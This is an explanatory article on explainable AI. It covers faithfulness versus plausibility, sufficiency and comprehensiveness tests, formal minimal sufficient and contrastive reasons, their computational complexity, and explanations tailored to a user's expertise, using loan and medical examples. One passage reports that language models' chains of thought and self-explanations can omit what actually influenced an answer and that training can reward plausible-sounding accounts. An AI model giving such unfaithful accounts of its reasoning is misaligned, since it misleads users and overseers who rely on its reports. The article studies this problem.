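# Explaining machine decisions in dialogue: how to be brief and stay faithful to the real decision process

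## What makes an explanation of a machine's decision faithful, and what makes it short?

The field of explainable artificial intelligence studies how to tell people why an automated system reached a particular decision. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems, and the people affected often want reasons. Most of these systems take in more information than anyone wants to read about, so an explanation has to leave some of it out while still describing how the system actually reached its decision.

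Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's score, and the applicant asks why. The bank could hand over a full trace, with every entry in the file, every number the model computed from it, and the final score next to the score needed for approval. This would be accurate, but almost no applicant could use it. The bank could instead reply, "You missed two payments last year," and the missed payments might really have caused the refusal. Or it could reply, "Your income is too low for this amount," when the model gave income almost no weight. Both short replies sound reasonable, and the applicant couldn't tell from the wording which one is true.

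### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the decision. A plausible explanation sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction and argued that researchers who blur it do harm. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may act on reasons the model never used. They suggest that this could be the worst case. An obviously poor explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

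Researchers cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it seems good, because the answers measure only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could judge an explanation's faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need it explained.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what its answer is based on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

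Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always fail to match that process in some cases. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a given task or range of cases.

### False statements and omissions

An explanation can fail by stating something false or by leaving out something that mattered. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these failures with two terms borrowed from logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Describing a program that adds up weighted factors as a few if-then rules makes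 the explanation less sound. If a program recommends music on the basis of many similar listeners but shows the user only some of them, its explanation is less complete.

In the loan case, the reply about income is unsound. The reply about missed payments is sound, but it is incomplete if the applicant's debts also affected the decision.

Some incompleteness is unavoidable. *How people detect incomplete explanations* notes that a causal explanation has, in theory, no end, because someone can always elaborate it further. The missed payments mattered because the model associated them with default, an association it learned from a particular set of past loans, and so on.

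For complex systems there is even a mathematical proof that something has to give. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, considered explanations of everything a system does, not just of one decision. They set a strict standard: from the explanation and any input, a fixed program must be able to compute the system's output probabilities as precisely as desired. Leaving out some small terms, they proved that

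expected prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task.

The prediction error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If the task is very complex and the model performs well, the explanation has to be long. Since people can read and remember only a limited amount, no explanation of such a system can be both fully faithful and understandable. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for the application. Their result does not rule out a short, entirely accurate account of a single refusal.

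### Testing whether the cited facts mattered

Two tests are in common use for explanations that consist of a list of facts. The sufficiency test keeps only the cited facts and checks whether the decision survives. The comprehensiveness test removes the cited facts and checks whether the decision changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for systems that point to evidence in a text, gave simple formulas for both:

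- sufficiency = (model's confidence given the whole case) − (confidence given only the cited facts)
- comprehensiveness = (confidence given the whole case) − (confidence given everything except the cited facts)

Somewhat confusingly, a good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose the bank's model is 90% confident in refusing the loan. Given only the missed payments, it is still 85% confident, so their sufficiency score is 0.05. Without them, its confidence falls to 30%, so their comprehensiveness score is 0.60. The missed payments therefore do well on both tests. If deleting the applicant's income lowers confidence only from 90% to 88%, income was probably not the reason.

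However, the tests can give different results. If either of two facts would be enough for a refusal, an explanation that cites only one passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the other fact still leads to a refusal when the cited one is removed. If the refusal requires both facts, an explanation that cites only one fails the sufficiency test but passes the comprehensiveness test.

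*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model that scores a case on four yes-or-no facts and gives a score of 1.00 when all four are present. The table compares three possible explanations, each citing two of the facts.

| Facts cited | Score with only these facts | Score without these facts | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
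|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Facts 2 and 3 are the best pair by sufficiency, and facts 3 and 4 are the best by comprehensiveness. Removing facts 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively, so ranking them by individual effect would select facts 1 and 2. That pair does worst on both tests because the facts interact, and their individual effects don't reliably predict their combined effect.

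Shanklin and colleagues attribute this disagreement to an ambiguity in bare lists of reasons, not to faulty measurement. Such a list can mean either "the decision depended on these" or "these were enough for the decision." In their view, whoever evaluates an explanation has to choose one meaning and justify that choice by the explanation's purpose.

It is also unclear what "removing" a fact involves. A tester can delete words from a text, but Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the result may look unlike anything the model normally receives, or may lack context the model needed. A loan application with no income makes little sense, so the tester has to fill in another value. Shanklin and colleagues favor values from an applicant who only just qualified, because a refused applicant wants to know why the bank said no rather than yes.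 An answer to such a question ("why this and not that?") is a contrastive explanation. The answer can depend on the comparison. The applicant's main shortcoming may be income if the comparison is a very wealthy borrower, but the missed payments if it is someone who barely qualified.

An explanation that passes a test by design can still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor decides using only those words. The selected words are always sufficient for the decision, since the predictor receives nothing else. The paper gives an invented film review whose writer found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. It classifies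 the review as negative for that reason, but passes on only the word "disappointed," from which the predictor also predicts "negative." A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will think that this word caused the decision, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed it. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received but misleads the reader about how the whole system reached its decision.

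### How to count length

The length of an explanation can be measured in different units. Shanklin and colleagues count the reasons in a loan notice. DeYoung and colleagues count tokens (words or pieces of words). For methods that score every word, they set the cutoff at the average length of the evidence people marked for the same task. Suzuki and Wang count the symbols in the text. For an argument made in stages, the natural unit is the step.

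An explanation can be short by one of these measures and still cover many details. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure for writing refusal notices, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, that groups related entries into broader factors. Several measures of credit history can become one factor and count as one reason. "Your credit history" may be faithful at that level of detail, but an applicant with a long record and one recent late payment could easily take it to mean that the record is too short, and then wait several years needlessly.

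Giving fewer reasons can also leave out the one the applicant most needs. The Wells Fargo procedure starts from the profile of an approved applicant and changes its factors, one at a time, to those of the refused applicant. It repeats this in every possible order and gives each factor its average effect on the risk score. Shanklin and colleagues work through an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the score, but only when they occur together. Whichever of the two is changed second gets all 4 points, so each averages 2. Overdue debts add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A notice with room for two reasons will name the overdue debts and the inquiries, and omit both of the factors that together add 4 points.

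This is correct as a ranking of average effects. But fixing *either* the short history or the heavy credit use would take 4 points off the score, more than fixing either of the problems in the notice. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

What an explanation can safely omit depends on the user, the person who receives it. A loan officer may need only the name of a factor, while a first-time borrower may need to know what it measures. A system that adapts to such differences needs a user model, a record or estimate of what the user knows, believes and wants to find out. In Chen, Li and colleagues' framework of human explanation, a person asked "why?" similarly considers what the asker believes, then tries to change those beliefs in the way most useful to the asker.

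### What there is to be faithful to

How far anyone can check an explanation depends on the kind of system that made the decision. Checking is easiest when the system follows rules a person can read. If a bank refuses every applicant with two missed payments in a year, the rule and the applicant's file together show why the bank refused them.

*Why Not?* (2026) shows that explanations can be checked strictly when planning software works under explicit constraints. When a user asks why a plan leaves out an action, the software forces the action into the plan and looks for constraints that now conflict. The explanation is sound if the constraints it cites are in the model, complete if together they make the action impossible, and minimal if dropping any one of them would make the action possible again. Software can verify all three properties. A close parallel for individual decisions is the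 minimal sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

A statistical model that has learned from thousands of past loans is harder to explain. It may combine its inputs in ways that no one can usefully interpret, but its owner can run it as often as needed. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) therefore defines evidence for an explanation as inherently faithful if running the model itself settles whether the central statement is true. "Without the missed payments, the model would have approved the loan" meets this standard, since the bank can change the entry and run the model again. Many popular methods do not meet it. Saliency maps, which mark the inputs that appear most important, and surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the original, can be informative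 but rely on approximations. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a designer's claim that a model is easy to interpret needs the same testing as any other claim.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, add a further difficulty because they can write their own explanations. A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before the answer. Neither is the computation itself, which consists largely of activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one piece of text. The factors that decided an answer may be present in those numbers without appearing in any text.

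This makes it easy for an explanation to be plausible without being faithful. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Transparent AI* that simpler models have this problem too, but that the size and design of language models make it worse. Training can also favor plausibility directly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if a system learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones, nothing guarantees that its explanations describe its own decisions.

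In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought that omits something that influenced the answer may be incomplete without being false. They note that a language model spreads its computation across many parts of the network at once, while a text proceeds one word at a time, so putting the computation into text necessarily loses information.

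Since no one can observe a language model's reasons directly, researchers rely on indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one based on simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the system would do in related cases. The observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, once with the explanation and once without it. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The test is practical and gives some credit to short but informative explanations, but it does not catch every omission. Zaman and Srivastava observe that a chain of thought may contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still fail to mention a hint in the question that influenced that answer.

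## How few facts are enough to account for a decision?

The sufficiency test does not show what would happen if the uncited facts had other values. Anyone with access to the whole model can go further and ask for a proof that the cited facts settle the decision whatever the other facts are. Research on such proofs is called formal explainability, and much of it is about finding the shortest list of facts that settles the decision.

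Take an invented lender that records three things about each applicant as 1 (yes) or 0 (no): a high income, no past default on a loan, and a long time in the same job. The lender approves an application if

3 × income + 2 × no default + 1 × long job ≥ 4.

An applicant with all three scores 6 and gets the loan.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

Write x for the applicant's case and f(x) for the model's decision. A set S of facts from x is a sufficient reason if

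f(x′) = f(x) for every possible case x′ that has the same values as x on the facts in S.

A sufficient set S is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called such a set a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, called the same thing an abductive explanation.

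The lender's approval has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is a high income with no default, which guarantees at least 5 points, and the other is a high income with a long job, which guarantees at least 4. A high income alone guarantees only 3 points, as do no default and a long job together, and 3 points are not enough for approval.

A minimal reason is not always the shortest one. Shih and colleagues describe a university admissions model that considers work experience, whether the student is applying for the first time, the entrance exam and grades. It admits a student who does well on all four, and that decision has three minimal reasons:

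- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

Each of these lists stops being a sufficient reason if any fact is removed, but only the two-fact list is a *minimum* reason, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer facts.

Even a minimum reason can be long. The same paper covers a model that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, the model's answer had 30 minimal reasons, and the shortest used nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues then trained four small neural networks on the same data and found minimal reasons of only three to five votes for the same record. So the length of a reason depends on the model as well as on the case. But a short reason isn't necessarily a sign of a good model, since a model that used only one of the 16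 votes would have the shortest reasons.

### Finding a reason by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal reason with a simple procedure:

1. Start with all the facts of the case.
2. Drop one fact.
3. Check whether the remaining facts still guarantee the decision. If they do, leave the dropped fact out. If they don't, put it back.
4. Do the same for every other fact, once each.

Suppose the lender drops "long job" first. "Income" and "no default" still guarantee approval, so "long job" stays out. The lender then tries dropping each of the other two facts, but neither is enough alone, so both stay. The result is {income, no default}. If the lender had dropped "no default" first, the result would have been {income, long job}.

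One pass is enough because if the guarantee fails without a fact, it will also fail without that fact later, when fewer facts remain.

Step 3 is difficult. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, a case that shares the remaining facts but gets a different decision. If the solver proves there is none, the guarantee holds. To use a solver on a neural network, Ignatiev and colleagues translated the network into a set of equations and inequalities. Their networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and the cases had 9 to 32 facts. Finding a minimal reason usually took less than a second, but the reasons contained 60.5% of the facts on average. In some cases one fact out of 14 was enough, and in others every fact was needed.

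They also tried networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, using images of 784 pixels. The program took about 53 seconds to find a minimal reason and kept 64% of the pixels on average. When it started at the top left corner and worked down, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation was logically correct but gave a person little idea of why the image looked like a 1 or a 3. When the program removed pixels far from the center first, it produced a different explanation of the same decision.

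### Facts that would change the decision

The approved applicant might instead ask what would have led to a refusal. In formal work, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts that can reverse the decision if only they change. The lender's approval has two such sets, {income} and {no default, long job}. The second set needs both facts because the applicant would still be approved with a score of 5 after losing only the long job, or 4 with only a default.

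These sets are closely related to the sufficient reasons:

| Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| income, no default | income |
| income, long job | no default, long job |

Every set on the left shares at least one fact with every set on the right, which makes it what mathematicians call a hitting set. The sets on the left are exactly the minimal hitting sets of those on the right, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this holds for any model that can be expressed in logic, building on work from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems.

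A sufficient reason must share a fact with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision by changing the facts in a contrastive explanation while leaving the sufficient reason intact, which is impossible because a sufficient reason guarantees the decision. Conversely, any set that shares a fact with every contrastive explanation is sufficient. If it weren't, some case would agree with the original on that set but get a different decision. The facts on which the two cases differ would then include a contrastive explanation that shares no fact with the set, contradicting the assumption.

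This duality gives a way to find a minimum reason, which deletion can't guarantee. The program in the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues repeatedly tries the smallest set of facts that the counterexamples so far allow. For the lender, it first tries the empty set. The solver might return an applicant whom the lender refuses and who differs only in having a low income, so the reason must include income. The program tries {income}. The solver returns a high earner whom the lender refuses and who has a default and a short job, so the reason must also include no default or a long job. The program then tries {income, no default}, the solver finds no counterexample, and the search ends. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrastive examples and then computing a hitting set is often faster than searching for a minimum reason directly.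 It can still take very long, and in the digit experiments the program found no minimum reason within an hour.

A contrastive explanation shows only that a change is possible. If the lender recorded income in dollars, the answer "income" would mean that some other income would reverse the decision, but not which one. It also assumes that everything else stays the same. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) therefore add the new values and the facts that must stay as they are for the new decision to be certain. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has a high income but also has a default and started their job recently. The fuller answer is, "Without the default you would have got the loan, provided your income stayed high." This holds however long the applicant has been in the job. The fuller answer is more useful to someone planning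 to apply again, since their other circumstances may change in the meantime.

### Accepting less than a full guarantee

A reason can be much shorter if it only has to hold most of the time. A set of facts is a probabilistic sufficient reason if, when those facts are fixed and the others are filled in at random, the decision stays the same with at least a chosen probability, δ. Setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary definition of a sufficient reason.

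For the lender, the probabilities are easy to count if every combination of the other facts is equally likely:

| Facts the applicant is known to have | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 37.5% |
| long job | 50% |
| no default | 50% |
| no default, long job | 50% |
| income | 75% |
| income, no default | 100% |
| income, long job | 100% |

Income alone preserves the approval in three of the four combinations of the other two facts, or 75%. Adding a second fact to income raises this to 100%. Which facts are chosen matters more here than how many, since no default and a long job together reach only 50%.

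An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to make the decision almost certain rather than guarantee it. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no facts. One fact is worth 1,000 points if true, the others are worth one point each, and the model's answer is yes if the total is at least 1,250. If all the facts are true, an explanation that guarantees this answer must include 251 of them, the large one and 250 others. But in a random case about half of the other 999 facts will be true, which is far more than 250. The large fact alone therefore preserves the decision with a probability above 99.9999%.

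The probability depends on how the other facts are filled in. The lender's 75% comes from treating them as coin flips. If only 5% of the lender's high-income applicants had both a default and a short job, income alone would give 95%, but if 40% had both, it would give 60%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) therefore defines these reasons over a chosen distribution. The choice can change which explanation counts as good enough, so a bank that reports "95%" should also report which population it used.

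Relaxing the guarantee also means that adding a true fact to a probabilistic reason can weaken it. Suppose another applicant has a high income, a default and a long job, which is just enough for approval. Income alone gives 75%, but income and the default together give only 50%, because approval then depends on the job. The deletion procedure can therefore leave unnecessary facts in the reason. With a target of 75%, a lender that tries to drop the job first will put it back, then drop the default and keep income. It ends with {income, long job}, although income alone meets the target.

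### How hard the search is

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about decision trees, linear models and standard layered neural networks. A decision tree runs a series of tests and follows a branch for each result. A linear model adds up weighted facts, as the lender does.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
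|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts sufficient? | easy | easy | hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard (NP-complete) | easy | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| In how many combinations of the other facts does the model say yes? | easy | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

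"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The labels in brackets are standard classes of difficult problems. No one knows an easy method for any of them, and most researchers believe none exists. These are worst-case results, so particular cases can still be quick to solve.

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model because its facts don't interact. The program ranks the facts by how much they help the decision and adds them in that order until the guarantee holds. For the lender, it adds income first and then no default. The smallest reason is hard to find for a decision tree, even though trees have a reputation for being easy to understand. Deletion can still find a minimal reason quickly because each check is easy, but that reason may not be the smallest.

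Probabilistic reasons are harder to find. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studied models built from arbitrary logical operations, which neural networks can imitate. Finding the smallest set of facts is difficult because there are many possible sets to try, and each needs its own probability calculation. Sampling largely solves the problem of computing probabilities, but not that of choosing a set. The paper proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a roughly right answer for the size of the smallest set. The method's answer could be too large by a factor almost as big as the number of facts, which is about what listing every fact would guarantee.

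*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that for decision trees, too, even a minimal probabilistic reason is hard to find, although a minimal reason that fully guarantees the decision is easy to find.

For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method that works if the user accepts a small error in δ. They argue that a refused customer who asks for a reason that holds for 95% of similar applicants won't mind if it holds for 94.9997%. The method picks a random target close to the requested one, estimates probabilities by sampling, and adds facts, starting with those that help most. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can aim slightly higher than the figure it gives the customer. The proof assumes that the unknown facts behave like independent coin flips, which is rarely true of loan applications.

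### Larger neural networks

Recent work has made the search faster for neural networks, mostly on image classifiers. It relies on verifiers, programs that prove statements about a network's output for every input in a range.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, first shrink the network by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network gives a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program checks whether the counterexample also changes the original network's decision. If it doesn't, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for small photographs, and from about six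 and a half hours to under three for traffic signs.

They also tested two popular methods that rely on sampling instead of proof. One, Anchors, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were truly sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. This comparison is a little harsh because Anchors aims only for a high probability, but it does show that reading its explanations as guarantees would usually be wrong.

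*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by dropping many pixels at once. This is risky because facts that can each be dropped alone can't always be dropped together. The lender, for example, can drop either no default or the long job, but not both. The approved applicant has a margin of 2 points, no default is worth 2 and the long job is worth 1, so dropping both would remove 3 points. The lender can avoid the mistake by checking this total against the margin. FAME does a similar check for a neural network. It computes an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the margin, and drops a group only if the limits add up to no more than the margin. The table compares its results, averaged over images, with those of VERIX+, the best earlier method.

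| Network | VERIX+: pixels kept | VERIX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Because it uses conservative limits, it may keep some pixels that an exact verifier would drop. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

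These guarantees are weaker than the lender's. In both papers, they hold only if the other pixels change slightly. FAME allows changes of at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. For a loan, this would be like promising the same decision if the applicant's other figures changed by a few percent, from which we could infer little about an applicant with a quite different file. A list of 122 pixels may help an engineer check a network, but it is not a brief explanation for anyone else. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced networks.

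### Who chooses among equally short reasons?

The lender can truthfully give {income, no default} or {income, long job}. Both have two facts, and the definition doesn't favor either. In practice, the choice depends on the order in which the program deletes facts, and whoever writes the program sets that order. A lender that would rather not discuss job length can have the program delete that fact first.

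The choice of which sufficient reason to show matters most when one of them is embarrassing. A decision may have one sufficient reason that includes a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, and another that doesn't. Showing only the second would be accurate but misleading. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) shows that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the model is biased.

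One option is to compute every minimal sufficient reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a fact appears in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation, so an auditor who wants to know whether ethnicity plays any part can search whichever list is easier to produce. For decision trees, that is the list of contrastive explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can always compute this full list efficiently.

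Another reply is to combine the reasons into what Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason. The lender's is "a high income, and either no default or a long job," which covers every reason while mentioning only three facts. The Republican's 30 reasons would not combine so neatly, and if the law limits how many reasons a notice can give, they may not all fit, so somebody would still have to choose among them. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest letting users set preferences over facts, so that the choice at least doesn't depend on an arbitrary deletion order.

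### Combinations that cannot occur

A sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision for every combination of the other facts, including combinations that no real applicant could have. Critics object that this makes explanations too long, because they include facts needed only to rule out these impossible combinations.

Suppose the lender counts a job as long only if it also pays a high income. Then no applicant can have a long job and a low income. The ordinary definition still covers such impossible applicants, so it requires {income, long job}. Once the program excludes them, the long job is enough by itself.

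*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) defines a sufficient reason using only the inputs that are possible, which gives shorter reasons. It also shows how to reuse existing software. To explain an approval, for instance, a program can treat every impossible application as approved, so that none of them counts as a counterexample.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring the rules can also produce a very large number of redundant explanations. Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage, the set of cases that each one explains. Under the lender's rule, {income, long job} and {long job} cover the same possible applicants, so the longer one is redundant. Their method can also work from a sample of real cases when nobody has written down the rules, but its guarantees then depend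 on the sample.

The shorter reason requires the reader to know more. "You have had your job for a long time" fully explains the approval only to someone who knows that the lender's definition of a long job includes a high income. An applicant who doesn't know this may think that income played no part, when it carried the most weight. A system can give only the facts a particular user needs, given what they already believe, but it then needs information about those beliefs.

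## How can a system adjust an explanation to the user's expertise?

The simplest user model is a single number for how much the user knows about a subject. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a medical program that uses such a number to decide which steps of its reasoning to mention. They built it at Stanford University in the early 1980s as an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules written by specialists. An earlier expert system, MYCIN, advised on antibiotics and explained a conclusion by showing the rules behind it, whatever the user's expertise. These rules often left out the medical mechanism, which a specialist would know but a student might need.

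### Choosing which steps to mention

The developer of Wallis and Shortliffe's program scores each medical concept for complexity (how hard it is) and importance (how much it matters for understanding the subject). Wallis and Shortliffe keep the scores separate because neither can be inferred from the other. For example, detailed biochemistry adds little to an understanding of hormone disorders but is essential for understanding glycogen storage diseases, though it is equally complex in both.

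Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. To explain a chain of causes, the program then follows these rules:

1. Set a range from the user's expertise up to a detail level, which is normally the expertise plus 2.
2. Mention every concept whose complexity falls within the range.
3. Always mention the first and last concepts in the chain.
4. Also mention any concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise.
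5. Bridge each gap with a broader statement. If A causes B and B causes C, but B is left out, the program states that A causes C.

The program therefore leaves out concepts that are too easy for the user as well as those that are too hard.

The main example is a chain from overactive parathyroid glands (hyperparathyroidism) to kidney stones. The table gives the scores and shows which concepts appear in each of three explanations of how the condition causes the stones.

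| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More cyclic AMP (a signaling molecule in cells) | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Too much calcium in the blood (hypercalcemia) | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
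| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

For a user with expertise 3, the allowed complexity range is 3 to 5. The answer has only two steps: hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, which causes kidney stones. It omits four concepts that are too complex for this user and "calcium-based kidney stones", which is too simple.

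If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the top of the range by 2, to 7. Bone breakdown and calcium in the urine now appear, but the events inside cells do not. The user then changes their expertise setting to 7 and asks how hyperparathyroidism leads to bone breakdown. The range is now 7 to 9, so the answer includes both cyclic AMP and osteoclasts.

In a second sample dialogue, the user's expertise is 6, so the range is 6 to 8. Hypercalcemia, with a complexity of 3, would normally drop out as too easy, but the importance rule keeps it because its importance of 8 is exactly 2 points above the user's expertise.

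This protection disappears as expertise rises. If a user at expertise 7 asked the original question, hypercalcemia would need an importance of 9 to stay in the explanation. By the program's rules, the answer would go straight from active osteoclasts to calcium in the urine, omitting hypercalcemia, one of the two most important concepts in the chain. Asking for more detail would not restore it, because that raises only the top of the range. Users who overrate their expertise have to lower their rating to see the easier steps.

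### Is the shorter answer still true?

The statement "hypercalcemia is caused by hyperparathyroidism" replaces a chain of four rules. It leaves out the intermediate steps but is still true of the program's reasoning, because the rules lead from one concept to the other and each links a cause to its effect.

A shortened explanation hides how uncertain the reasoning is. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a program that gives each rule a certainty factor and combines the factors along the chain using MYCIN's method, which multiplies them when the chain is simple. The four rules leading to hypercalcemia have factors of 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.6, which gives about 0.49. The three rules from hypercalcemia to kidney stones give 0.45, so the factor for the whole chain is only about 0.22. Answers at every level of detail say only "is caused by," but a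 longer answer at least lets a doctor question the weak step from bone breakdown to hypercalcemia, which the two-step answer omits.

An explanation can also match the program's reasoning faithfully but leave out facts about the body. Wallis and Shortliffe note that they simplified the chain by omitting one way parathyroid hormone acts on the kidney, which is to reduce the calcium in urine. No setting for expertise or detail could add this effect to an explanation, because it isn't in the program.

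When several causes lead to the same result, a short answer can also hide how they combine. In another sample dialogue, the program first attributes a patient's high calcium to immobilization and cancer, which leaves open whether both were needed. The detailed answer shows that the two act by separate routes. Long immobilization makes osteoclasts more active, while cancer invades the bone directly.

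The link between two simple concepts can be complicated, so rules have their own complexity scores. If a rule is too complex for the user, the program adds a short passage explaining the mechanism. The system's builder writes this passage by hand, and the program doesn't use it in its reasoning. If someone later changed the rule without updating the passage, the explanation would no longer match the reasoning.

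### Other ways to find out what a user knows

A self-rating is quick to collect, but if it is wrong, it stays wrong until somebody changes it. The same is true of broader labels, such as the four levels (beginner, advanced, practitioner and expert) used by GUIDON, a teaching program based on MYCIN. Wallis and Shortliffe proposed but did not build a feature that would revise the estimate of a user's expertise before answering a question about something they were assumed to know. They also suggested recording expertise separately for different parts of a subject, since a heart specialist may know little about hormones.

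Another option is a stereotype, a ready-made profile for a type of user, such as a first-time investor. Kass and Finin (1988) argue in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* that stereotypes are tedious to write and prone to error. Asking users what they know takes time, and their answers may be mistaken. Kass and Finin recommend starting with a general profile and refining it with inferences from what the user says.

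Their program, GUMAC, draws these conclusions in the background while an investment adviser program interviews the user. They based its rules on recordings of a radio show on which callers asked for financial advice. The main ones are:

- If a user mentions a Treasury bill's interest rate, assume that they know something about Treasury bills and interest rates.
- If a user volunteers a fact in answer to a question, assume that they think it is relevant.
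- If a user leaves out a fact that the program needs, assume that there is a gap in their understanding, or that they can't supply the fact or expect the program to manage without it.
- If a user knows several examples of a category, assume that they know the category too.

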